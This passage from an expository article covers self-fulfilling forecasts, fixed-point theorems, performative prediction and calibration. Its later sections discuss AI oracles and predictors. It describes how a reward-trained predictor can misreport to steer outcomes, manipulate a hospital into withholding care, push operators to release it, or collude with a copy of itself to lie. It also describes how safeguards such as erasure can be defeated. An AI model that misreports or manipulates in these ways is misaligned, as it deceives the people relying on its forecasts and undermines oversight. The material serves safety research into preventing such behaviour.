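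Only a downward jump can rule out a correct forecast, though. If supporters instead abandon the party when it seems doomed, it might get 3% after a forecast below 5% and 7% otherwise. The reaction still jumps, but upward, and 3% and 7% are both correct forecasts. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, and only a downward jump can take it from above to below without touching the diagonal. Henshel's doubt therefore applies to forecasts that people act against, but not to bank runs and bandwagons.

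Other critics attacked the use of mathematics itself. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), published in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, argues that the real burden of Simon's proof is "protosociological" rather than mathematical, and that his approach makes people's reactions to social knowledge look like a marginal irregularity. Aubert likewise doubted that mathematics could establish facts about society, even facts about what is possible. Simon's theorem shows that a correct public forecast exists if the reaction is continuous. This refutes the claim that publication always makes a forecast wrong, and only observation can show which electorates satisfy the condition. The two objections would be decisive against a proof that some actual electorate is predictable, but Simon did not offer one. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, claimed only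 that a correct prediction exists in "most cases" of self-defeating public predictions.

Jordan (1980), in *On the Predictability of Economic Events*, found a more serious limit within economics. Jordan modelled people exchanging goods under uncertainty and asked whether a public prediction would be statistically correct if they believed it. Even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a prediction that meets this condition may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

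An invented market shows how extra data can cause this. Millers know whether the year is wet or dry, but brewers do not, and they order their barley after hearing a price forecast. In wet years millers want more barley, while brewers would want less if they knew the year was wet. When both groups know, the two effects cancel and the price is 10 in wet and dry years alike. When the brewers don't know, the price is 12 in wet years and 8 in dry ones.

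Suppose the forecaster knows which kind of year it is. If he announces different prices for the two kinds, the brewers can work out which year it is, and the price is 10 both times, so at least one announcement is wrong. If he announces the same price for both, the brewers learn nothing, and the price is 12 or 8 depending on the year, so the announcement is wrong in at least one kind of year. A forecaster who ignored the weather could correctly announce that 12 and 8 are equally likely. Each brewer responds sensibly to what he knows, but their reaction still jumps, because any difference between the two announcements, however small, reveals the year, and equal announcements do not.

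### Several forecasts that would each come true

When a correct public forecast exists, it may not be the only one. The newspaper that predicts a bank run has three correct forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and Brouwer's theorem gives no reason to print one rather than another.

The fixed points differ in how errors change when the newspaper tries to correct them by printing whatever probability resulted from its last forecast. Near a fixed point, each correction multiplies the remaining error by roughly the slope of the reaction function f at that point. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9. A small error therefore shrinks near 0.1 and 0.9, which are called *stable* fixed points, and grows near 0.6, which is *unstable*. If the newspaper starts at 0.59, its forecasts drift down to 0.1, and if it starts at 0.61, they drift up to 0.9.

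An unstable forecast is as correct as a stable one when published exactly, and a small misprint makes the forecast only slightly wrong the first time. For example, printing 0.61 instead of 0.6 makes the probability of a run about 0.612. But a forecaster who finds his numbers by trial and error will never settle on 0.6.

Smaller corrections help in some cases. In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations by a fraction α of their last error. A population in which everyone does the opposite of what they expect from others oscillates forever if α = 1, but settles down if α is smaller. Smaller corrections also help a forecaster facing f(p) = 1 − p, who alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 if he corrects himself fully. If he moves only halfway, he goes from 0.9 to 0.5 in one step. They do not help near the newspaper's fixed point of 0.6, where the reaction pushes the forecast further in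 the direction of its error, and a smaller step only slows the drift.

If the reaction is weak enough, neither problem arises. Suppose that changing the forecast by any amount changes the outcome by at most k times as much, for some fixed k below 1. A theorem that Stefan Banach proved in 1922 then implies that there is exactly one fixed point and that repeated correction converges to it from any starting forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner apply this to companies that repeatedly retrain a predictive model on data that the previous version has altered. Retraining converges on a single stable model if εβ/γ is below 1, where ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, β how strongly the slope of the training error responds to shifted data, and γ how sharply that error curves upward away from its minimum. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most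 εβ/γ.

At the other extreme, every forecast is correct in Palacio-Vera's model if everybody fully believes the forecaster and does what they expect others to do, so that the outcome f(p) equals the forecast p. If the outcome is instead always half the announced figure, a forecaster who understands this can falsely announce 7/8 while correctly expecting 7/16 in private. A public forecast of zero would be correct under this rule, although Palacio-Vera concludes that no correct public prediction is possible.

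### Reporting a set instead of a number

A forecaster with several correct forecasts influences events by picking one. This worries Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, because one proposal for making advanced AI safer is to build "oracles" that answer questions and have no goals of their own. Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers will influence people, since people ask in order to act on what they learn. The danger he sees is discretion. If several answers would come true, a capable system could learn to choose the one that leads to the world it prefers. (Whether a predictor rewarded for accuracy would report a self-consistent answer at all is a further problem.)

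Heitzig's example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and the effort and money that go into the company depend on it. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number the true probability. Of these, 0.1 and 0.9 are stable and 0.8 is unstable. If the oracle declines to answer, the chance of success is 0.4, which Heitzig calls the baseline.

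He proposes that the oracle report a *credal set*, a set C of probabilities, instead of a single number. Let f(C) be the probability of success after the oracle announces C, so that f({0.9}) = 0.9 and, for the empty set, f(∅) = 0.4. A natural first requirement is that f(C) belong to C. Kakutani's theorem doesn't help here, because it concerns rules that turn a point into a set, and f turns a set into a point. The requirement is also too weak, because it allows both {0.1} and {0.9}. No solution is a subset of both, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. It also allows the useless answer "somewhere between 0 and 1".

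Heitzig therefore requires more. A founder who hears C may narrow it down to any part C′ of C and act on that. The answer should survive every such reading, and it should contain nothing that no reading would produce:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Let F(C) be the right-hand side, the set of all results that some reading of C would bring about. A suitable answer is then a fixed point of F. Enlarging C only adds readings, so F(C) never loses members. A function with this property is called *isotone*. The Knaster–Tarski theorem states that every isotone function from a complete lattice to itself has a least fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which every group of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The subsets of [0, 1], ordered by inclusion, are one example, with unions and intersections as the bounds. For sets, the proof takes four steps.

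1. Call C *closed under reactions* if F(C) ⊆ C. The whole interval [0, 1] is such a set. Let L be the intersection of all of them.
2. L lies inside every such C, so F(L) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. Since this holds for each of them, F(L) ⊆ L.
3. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(L)) ⊆ F(L). So F(L) is also closed under reactions, and L ⊆ F(L).
4. Hence F(L) = L. Every other fixed point is closed under reactions and therefore contains L.

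The proof does not require continuity. The oracle reports L, the least fixed point, which is unique, so no choice is needed. L always contains the baseline, because one possible way to read the answer is to ignore it. If the announcement has no effect on the event, L contains only the single correct probability.

### What the founder hears

The oracle can build L from below. It starts with the empty set, adds the baseline 0.4, then the result of announcing 0.4, then the results of announcing every combination of those two numbers, and so on. If f is continuous and the oracle also includes the limits of these numbers, the process approaches L.

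To calculate an answer, Heitzig assumes that the founder reacts to the midpoint of the announced range, and that ambiguity unsettles her, which pulls the result back towards 0.4 as the range widens. The first numbers are 0.40, 0.31 and 0.27. The complete set fills the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and has isolated points between there and 0.40. It contains neither of the optimistic answers, 0.8 and 0.9, because the baseline lies below the unstable value 0.8 and the process therefore moves down to 0.1.

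A filled range with loose points attached is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers an oracle that may announce only intervals. Let g(p) be the result of announcing the single number p. His theorem has two conditions:

- g is continuous and never decreases as p rises.
- Announcing a range never leads to a result outside the range of results that its individual values would produce ("no overshoot").

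The least interval then runs from the baseline a to p*, the limit of the sequence a, g(a), g(g(a)), and so on. Since g never decreases, this sequence moves in only one direction, so it converges, and because g is continuous, its limit is a fixed point. The sequence cannot pass another fixed point q, because if x is above q then g(x) is at least g(q) = q.

The founder's dislike of ambiguity violates the second condition. If she reacted only to the midpoint, the theorem would apply. The sequence would fall from 0.40 to 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14 and so on towards 0.1, and the oracle would answer "between 0.1 and 0.4". This answer is easy to understand, but it gives up part of the original requirement. Announcing any number between 0.1 and 0.4 leads to a result of at most 0.31, so 0.35 is in the answer only because an interval includes every number between its endpoints.

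The answer also depends heavily on the baseline. With the same founder and the same three self-consistent values, a baseline of 0.79 gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.79, while a baseline of 0.81 gives the interval from 0.81 to 0.9. Heitzig defends this because where a person ends up after repeated corrections does depend on the baseline they start from. He rejects the simpler rule of extending the interval to the nearest stable value. From a baseline of 0.6 that value is 0.9, but if the founder heard "between 0.6 and 0.9" and settled on 0.6, her chance of success would be about 0.54, outside the announced range. Heitzig's defence is reasonable for somebody who consults the oracle repeatedly, but weaker for a founder who asks once, since the baseline then matters only as a description of what would have happened if the oracle had refused to answer.

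Heitzig's even-handed variant removes most of this dependence. It is the smallest fixed point of F that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single number. For the founder it runs from 0.1 to 0.9, which treats all three values alike but tells her very little. After hearing this interval, the unsettled founder succeeds with probability 0.41. The oracle can calculate this in advance but can't tell her, because hearing 0.41 would lower her chance to about 0.32. Heitzig leaves open whether the least or the even-handed answer is better. The oracle's designers must choose between them and decide whether it may report only intervals. This moves the discretion from the system to its designers, who can at least write the rule down beforehand.

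The Knaster–Tarski theorem does not require continuity, so the method gives an answer even for the Ann who takes the bridge exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Suppose that she takes it nine times in ten without a forecast and reacts to the midpoint of any range. Announcing 0.9 makes the probability 0, and announcing 0 makes it 1. The least set is {0, 0.9, 1}, and however Ann reads it, the resulting probability is in the set. If the oracle may report only intervals, its answer is the whole range from 0 to 1. Ann cannot falsify this answer, but it is too wide for the ferryman to know whether to expect her.

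To calculate any of these sets, the oracle needs to know f for every answer it might give, but it sees an outcome only for the answer it publishes. Heitzig calls this an open problem. He suggests training one network to predict the results of hypothetical answers and using a separate, fixed search to choose what to publish, so that training rewards the network for accuracy and not for which answer gets chosen.

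## What a predictor rewarded for accuracy will report

Suppose that Ann's reaction function is f(p) = 0.5p + 0.3 and that the forecaster knows it. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.6. His employer scores him by squared error: if he announces p, he loses (1 − p)² when Ann takes the bridge and p² when she takes the ferry. This is a proper scoring rule, which would reward honesty if Ann ignored forecasts. Because she reacts, his expected loss is

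f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The loss falls steadily as p rises. It is 0.24 when he announces 0.6 and reaches its minimum, 0.20, when he announces that Ann is certain to take the bridge. That forecast is false, because after hearing it she takes the bridge with probability 0.8.

It pays because the expected loss has two parts:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first part is the forecaster's error. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the true probability, and it is largest when f(p) is 1/2. If he reports 0.6, the two parts are 0 and 0.24. If he reports 1, they are 0.04 and 0.16. He therefore does better by reporting 1, because the error this adds is smaller than the uncertainty about Ann that it removes.

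The size of the error depends on how strongly she reacts. Each reaction function in this table is a straight line with its fixed point at 0.6.

| Slope of f | Best-paying report | Resulting probability | Error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.575 | 0.6125 | 0.0375 | 0.239 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.027 | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.200 |
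| 0.8 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.080 |

In the last row the error is small again, but only because Ann does almost anything the forecaster says. Someone who checked his record would find him fairly accurate and might not notice that he had raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.92.

The newspaper that predicts a bank run faces a worse version of this. Its self-consistent forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 have expected squared errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. If it instead prints that a run is certain, the probability of a run becomes 0.946 and the expected squared error is only 0.054, so an editor who cared only about squared error would print that.

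### Why honest reports almost never pay best

A different scoring rule would not remove the problem. Every proper rule for a yes-or-no event corresponds to a convex curve G, where G(q) is the best expected score available when the true probability is q. If g is the slope of G, a forecaster who reports p when the truth is q expects

G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

This is the height at q of the tangent to the curve at p. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so the best choice is p = q. For squared error, G(q) = −q(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 1/2.

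With a reacting public, q is f(p), and the forecaster's choice of p moves both the tangent and the point at which his employer reads it. A small increase in p changes his expected score at the rate

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards influence over the event. The first term is zero at a fixed point, so a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be the best report only if the second term is also zero there. This requires either that Ann's reaction is flat at that point or that G has its minimum there.

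Oesterheld and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a distribution that gives no particular combination of value and slope a positive probability, then with probability 1, no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is an optimal report. The theorem also covers forecasts over more than two outcomes.

Their proof that even a unique fixed point may not score best starts with the case where Ann acts with exactly the probability she hears forecast, so that f(p) = p. Every forecast is then self-consistent, but some score higher than others. If her reaction function is shifted very slightly towards some value p*, only p* remains self-consistent, but the scores hardly change, so a forecast that scored higher than p* still does.

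When the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two terms cancel, which gives the size of the error:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

For squared error the last factor is p − 1/2, so in the table's row with slope 0.4 the error is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If the slope never exceeds L in size, the error is at most L/2. If L is also below 1, the report is at most L/(2(1 − L)) from the fixed point. For the version of Ann with slope 0.5, the error is 0.2 against a limit of 0.25, and the distance from the fixed point is 0.4 against a limit of 0.5. The logarithmic rule has a lower limit on the error, about 0.22L. This rule scores a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and developers use it to train language models.

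These are worst cases, so Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated typical ones. They generated 1,000 random linear reactions to forecasts over five outcomes and found the best-scoring report under squared error for 948 of them. The average straight-line distance, treating each list of five probabilities as a point, was 0.10 between that report and the probabilities it produced, and 0.15 between the report and the fixed point. The reactions were invented, so these averages are weak evidence about real markets or electorates, but they show that large errors don't require a specially constructed example.

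### Choosing a better reward

The formula for the error suggests choosing a rule for which g/g′ is small everywhere. If g(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K, and the error is at most L/K. With K = 50, the Ann with slope 0.5 gets a forecast of 0.62 and then takes the bridge with probability 0.61. For two outcomes, an employer who knows a limit on the slope can make the error as small as desired.

However, such a rule penalizes errors very unevenly. A small misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score in proportion to g′, so with K = 50 the loss is about 4,000 times as large when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A human forecaster would have little reason to work on questions near 1/2, and a trained network might learn almost nothing about them. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule this accurate has the same defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted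 error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the outcome reacts only weakly to the prediction, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to the strength of the reaction.

### Stable and optimal predictions

In a 2020 paper with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner introduced the machine learning terms for the two kinds of forecast in these examples. A prediction is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected loss when its influence on the outcome is taken into account. It is *performatively stable* if no other prediction would have a lower expected loss with the outcomes it produces held fixed. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones.

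The 2020 paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin. Its chance of heads is 1/2 + μ + ε(p − 1/2), where p is the forecast, μ is the coin's own bias, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The stable forecast is 1/2 + μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one is 1/2 + μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.06 and ε = 0.4, the forecasts are 0.6 and 0.8, as in the table's row with slope 0.4. The two forecasts are equal only if ε is zero.

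Researchers disagree about whether to aim for stable or optimal predictions. The 2020 paper proves that, under certain conditions on the loss, all stable and optimal predictions lie near each other if the data react weakly to predictions. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, reply that stable predictions can be far from optimal, and develop methods for minimising the loss directly. Minimising it directly makes sense if the loss measures what the user cares about, such as money a lender fails to recover. If the loss measures only accuracy, this approach rewards a forecaster for making people more predictable, and the stable forecast is the one people can rely on.

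The usual way of training a network tends towards the stable forecast, even if nobody planned it. The network makes a report, an outcome occurs, and the training software calculates how a slightly different report would have scored on the same outcome. This calculation ignores that a different report might have led to a different outcome. Programmers call this a *stop-gradient*, because the software treats the outcome as a constant when it computes the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network.

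For the Ann with slope 0.5, the loss changes with p at two rates:

- With the outcome held fixed, the rate is 2(p − f(p)) = p − 0.6.
- Through the report's influence on Ann, it is 0.5 − p.

Stop-gradient training uses only the first rate, so it moves the report to 0.6 from either side. The two rates add up to −0.1 for every p, so training that used both would raise the report to 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this kind of training converges to a fixed point if it starts close enough and the event reacts weakly enough to the prediction there. They also show that a prediction market comes close to a fixed point if each trader is small, since no trader gains much by influencing the event.

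The protection is easy to lose. A system that tries different reports and repeats those that scored well will learn the optimal report, because the scores include the effects of its reports. The same happens if developers train many networks normally and keep whichever scored best overall. If a network was trained only on historical data, which its reports could not have affected, its performance there gives no evidence of how it will behave once people read its reports.

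### Answers that nobody reads

Another approach is to reward the forecaster only when he cannot have influenced the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an AI oracle that might otherwise use its answers to manipulate people. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. The oracle writes down its answer.
2. With a small probability, a random device triggers an "erasure". Nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the event and pays the oracle by a proper scoring rule.
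3. Otherwise the oracle receives nothing, and its operators shut it down before they read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer is erased and so affects nobody. Its best report is therefore the expected outcome given that nobody reads the report, and an answer that persuaded people to release the oracle would earn nothing.

The obvious objection is that this forecasts what happens when nobody sees the prediction, which can differ from what happens when people do. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's own experiment, a small network learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company's profit was a fixed number b. If investors saw it, the profit was 0.7b plus 0.6 times the prediction. The network learned only from cases where the prediction was erased before anyone saw it, and its error in those cases fell to zero. But a company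 that would have made 6 without a published forecast made 7.8 when investors saw the network's prediction of 6. A self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5.

How much this matters depends on the question. An investor wants to know what the profit will be after the prediction is published, while somebody who asks about future dangers wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on the answer, and hopes to prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who use oracles to identify risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

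Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, two of Oesterheld's co-authors, raise practical objections in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. After an erasure, the operators still want an answer and will probably ask again in other words. If they read the second answer, it may influence the event on which the automatic system scores the first. Two oracles can also undo each other's protection. Suppose two companies each ask their own oracle about the price of computer chips. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's. If both report the same self-consistent price, each is correct to do so, and erasure no longer prevents them from reporting a fixed point.

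Another option is to ask about a world in which nobody can build oracles. That world might differ too much from ours for the answer to be useful, and nobody knows how to train a system to predict it, since there are no outcomes from it to score predictions against.

### Forecasts for each possible response

A forecaster can also avoid influencing an event by predicting what will follow each possible response to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above one half. In the paper's simplified model, an outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it, so no single forecast is correct. But the forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is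 correct whatever the government does.

This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the listed responses. Boeken and colleagues show that if we know only which variables affect which, no weaker condition guarantees a correct forecast. In practice the list may be too coarse. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines a diner who asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant. A low forecast for one restaurant may lead her to order something cheap there, so the forecast affects her meal even after she has chosen where to eat.

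Even with a complete list, the forecaster may have a reason to lie. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient dies with probability 0.9 without extra care and 0.2 with it. No single forecast is self-consistent, and under squared error the one with the lowest expected loss is exactly 70%, the highest that does not trigger the care. Suppose the hospital instead asks for both conditional forecasts and chooses the option with the lower predicted mortality. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.9 without the care and 0.2 with it, the hospital gives the care, and his expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If he reports 0.9 without it and 0.95 with it, the hospital withholds the care, so the false forecast of 0.95 is never tested and his expected loss is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

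Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. If the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can guarantee that an honest forecast gets the highest expected score. They also constructed an asymmetric rule that works, but such a rule has to include which outcomes the decision maker prefers.

One way around the result is to test every forecast occasionally. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, study markets in which experts predict the effects of several actions before someone chooses among them. Their solution requires the decision maker to take every action with some positive probability and to divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose that the hospital follows the better forecast 99 times in 100 and does the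 opposite once. If the forecasts favour extra care, the forecaster's expected loss is

0.99 × (loss with care)/0.99 + 0.01 × (loss without care)/0.01.

The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the two losses. That sum is the same whichever option the forecasts favour, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the hospital towards one of them. He minimises the sum by forecasting honestly for both options.

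But the hospital must then deny some patients care that it believes they need. In this example, seven in every thousand patients would die as a result. Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to such choices, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they act. Making the bad choice rarer reduces the harm, but it also makes the tests rarer and the payments larger, so a network would need far more data to learn from them. Boeken and colleagues show that randomising without adjusting the payments is not enough. For any ordinary scoring rule that meets a mild condition, they construct a case in which a false forecast about an action that is actually taken scores higher than the truth, even though every action has a positive chance of being taken.

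The hospital could instead pay the forecaster according to the patient's fate, say 1 for survival and 0 for death. The forecaster would then want the hospital to give the care, but he would earn the same from any pair of forecasts that led it to do so. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a bonus for accuracy that is smaller than the difference in expected benefit between any two actions. In the example that difference is 0.7, so a bonus of up to 0.6 could never make it worthwhile to mislead the hospital, and the forecaster would report the correct chance of death if the patient receives the care. The hospital must know a lower limit on the difference in advance and put a value on every outcome. Under this scheme, an AI oracle would also be rewarded for bringing about particular outcomes, which its designers wanted to avoid.

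### Competing predictors

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more predictors and reward each one with its score minus the average score of the others. If one predictor steers the hospital towards a more predictable option, all of them can predict more easily, so that predictor's relative score does not improve. The part of the loss due to unavoidable uncertainty cancels when the scores are subtracted.

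The hospital also needs a rule for conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main version, it takes the most favourable forecast for each option and then chooses the option that looks best. Suppose both predictors forecast 0.9 without care and falsely forecast 0.95 with it. The hospital withholds the care, both are right about the option taken, and both score zero. Either predictor can do better by honestly forecasting 0.2 with care. The hospital then gives the care, and the honest predictor's average penalty is 0.16 against its rival's 0.7225, so on average it scores 0.5625 and the rival scores −0.5625. The pair of false forecasts is therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

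Hudson proves that it is an equilibrium for all the predictors to be honest, and that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action without having to randomise. Among symmetric scoring rules, only those of this zero-sum form can achieve this for every set of preferences the decision maker might have. Predictors may still misreport the effects of actions the decision maker doesn't take, though not too drastically. If the decision maker also wants accurate forecasts for some of those actions, it can choose at random among the actions it finds acceptable, without risking the terrible ones.

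Hudson tested the method in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately included the predictions' influence on the choice of action, so that manipulation could improve a predictor's score. Networks trained alone became very accurate about the actions taken. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first but then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the results kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson used several methods to retrain networks that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum competition between two slightly different predictions from the same network reduced the manipulation faster and further than stop-gradient training.

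The proofs assume that all predictors have the same information. If they don't, the hospital's rule may lead it to follow an optimistic predictor and ignore a better-informed one. The method also requires each predictor to try to outscore the others. Two copies of a model that submit the same dishonest prediction both score zero, as they would if both were honest, so lying together would not lower their scores if neither was trying to outscore the other.

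### Scoring the error alone

Boeken and colleagues remove the reward for predictability with a single forecaster. They estimate how much of the loss is due to unavoidable uncertainty and charge the forecaster only for the rest. Suppose that he gives Ann the same forecast p on n mornings and that she takes the bridge on a fraction r of them. He then loses

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The first term alone would overstate his error, because r differs from the true probability by chance. The second term corrects for this, so the expected loss is exactly (p − f(p))². For the Ann with slope 0.5, the expected loss is now 0 if he announces 0.6 and 0.04 if he announces 1, so he does best by reporting honestly.

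The formula requires at least two mornings with the same forecast and the same reaction, so it cannot score a forecast of a single election or bank run. It also leaves the forecaster indifferent between fixed points, since none of them carries a penalty. In the hospital, it removes the forecaster's reason to lie about extra care but gives him no reason to tell the truth, because the false forecast of 0.95 still goes untested. If Ann takes the bridge exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, every forecast carries a penalty, and the smallest is 0.25, for a forecast of 0.5.

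## Randomised forecasts against an agent that reacts

If Ann takes the bridge exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, no single announcement to her is right. A forecaster who speaks to her every morning can aim for a looser standard, which looks only at his record and doesn't require him to know her reaction function. The standard is *calibration*: of all the mornings on which he announced 0.7, Ann should have taken the bridge on about 70%, and the same should hold for every other number he used. Suppose that in T mornings he announces the number d on n(d) of them, and that Ann takes the bridge on a fraction r(d) of those. His calibration error is

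K = Σ (n(d)/T) × |r(d) − d|,

where the sum runs over all the numbers he used. K is the average distance between forecast and frequency.

### Dawid and Oakes

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid proved that a forecaster who derives every forecast from one initial set of beliefs (a *prior*) by the rules of probability must expect to be calibrated, however badly his prior fits Ann. If his record then shows that he isn't, he cannot adjust later forecasts to compensate without breaking those rules. A prior that was calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes would remove the conflict, but Dawid thought the existence of one "doubtful although not impossible".

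In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) proved the title's claim in one page by letting the event's probability depend on the forecast. After a forecast of x, the event has probability x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x if x is higher. This function has no fixed point, so if a forecaster keeps repeating any one number, the event's long-run frequency will differ from it. The argument applies to any method that computes a definite forecast from the past, with or without a prior. The error can be tiny, though. For example, if a forecaster always announces 0.501, the event will happen 49.9% of the time, an error of 0.002.

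The rule that later writers use does more damage. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, credit the impossibility to Oakes and to a paper that Dawid published the same year, and illustrate it with an agent who behaves like the Ann with the threshold at 0.5. Here a forecaster tries to correct himself against her:

| Morning | Forecast | Ann takes | Distance between forecast and outcome |
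|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | ferry | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.30 | bridge | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.51 | ferry | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.49 | bridge | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.51 | ferry | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.49 | bridge | 0.51 |

His calibration error is 0.59, and no method can bring it below 0.5. Ann always does the same thing after the same number, so the frequency is 0 after every forecast of 0.5 or more and 1 after every lower one. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help if she knows his method.

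### Drawing the forecast at random

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, let the forecaster randomise, for example by tossing a coin to choose between announcing 0.3 and 0.6. They proved that he can then make his calibration error as small as he likes in the long run, whatever the sequence of outcomes. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true", and that publication took seven years.

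Hart's own proof, from 1995, uses the minimax theorem that von Neumann published in 1928. The theorem applies to every two-player game with finitely many strategies, provided the players may mix them. If a player can secure some average result against each opposing strategy separately, mixed or not, then a single mixed strategy secures it against all of them. In matching pennies, for example, Even has a reply to any probabilities Odd chooses that avoids losing on average, and tossing a fair coin achieves this against all of them.

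The proof treats forecasting as a game in which Ann wants K to be large and the forecaster wants it to be small.

1. The forecaster may announce only N evenly spaced numbers (for N = 10, these are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95), and the game lasts T mornings. Both players therefore have finitely many strategies.
2. Suppose he knew Ann's strategy, including any odds she uses. Each morning he could calculate the probability p that she takes the bridge, given everything that has happened so far. He announces the nearest permitted number, which is at most 1/(2N) away.
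3. Ann's actual choices will differ from these probabilities by chance. The differences tend to cancel, and they add at most ½√(N/T) to the expected value of K. This is no more than 1/(2N) once T is at least N³.
4. He therefore has a reply to each of her strategies that keeps the expected error at or below 1/N. By the minimax theorem, some mixed strategy does so against all of them.

An expected error of 0.1 takes 1,000 mornings, and an error of 0.01 takes a million.

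This shows that a method exists but does not give one. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives one that a person could carry out by hand. For each number on his list, the forecaster tracks the error, which is the gap between that forecast and how often Ann has taken the bridge after it. If some number has no error, he announces it. Otherwise he finds two neighbouring numbers where Ann has taken the bridge more often than forecast after the lower one and less often than forecast after the higher one, and he picks one of the two at random. He sets the probabilities so that the weighted errors cancel, which gives the number with the smaller error the higher probability.

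In the table, 0.49 and 0.51 form such a pair. After two forecasts of 0.49, the forecaster should have seen 0.98 bridge crossings on average and saw 2, a surplus of 1.02. After two forecasts of 0.51 he should have seen 1.02 and saw none. The errors are equal, so on the seventh morning he tosses a fair coin between the two numbers. Suppose that Ann must now choose before the coin lands. The combined miscount changes as follows:

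| Ann's choice | If he draws 0.49 | If he draws 0.51 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | grows by 0.51 | shrinks by 0.49 | grows by 0.01 |
| Ferry | shrinks by 0.49 | grows by 0.51 | grows by 0.01 |

Neither choice lets her add more than 0.01 on average, whereas before she added 0.51 every morning. If she reacts by taking the ferry every day, the surplus at 0.49 disappears and he moves to lower pairs until his forecasts are near 0, where they are correct. Foster and Hart prove that in the long run the expected error is at most half the gap between neighbours, here 0.01. They suggest calling the method "backcasting" because he only arranges for today's error to offset earlier ones, without trying to foresee what Ann will do.

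### What Ann may see

The coin helps only because Ann chooses before it lands. If she hears the forecast first, she takes the bridge after 0.49 and the ferry after 0.51, and the miscount grows by 0.51 each time. The minimax proof fails at its second step because the probability p now depends on what the forecaster announces, and no announcement is close to the probability it produces.

The theorems differ in how much they let her react to. In the table, "today's number" means the forecast he actually announces.

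| Result | How he forecasts | What Ann's choice may depend on | What he can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakes | Definite number | Today's number | Never exact calibration against every reaction |
| Foster and Vohra | Random draw | The odds of the draw, but not today's number | Calibration error as small as he likes |
| Foster and Hart, 2021 (hand method) | Random draw between neighbours | The odds of the draw, but not today's number | Calibration error of at most half the gap |
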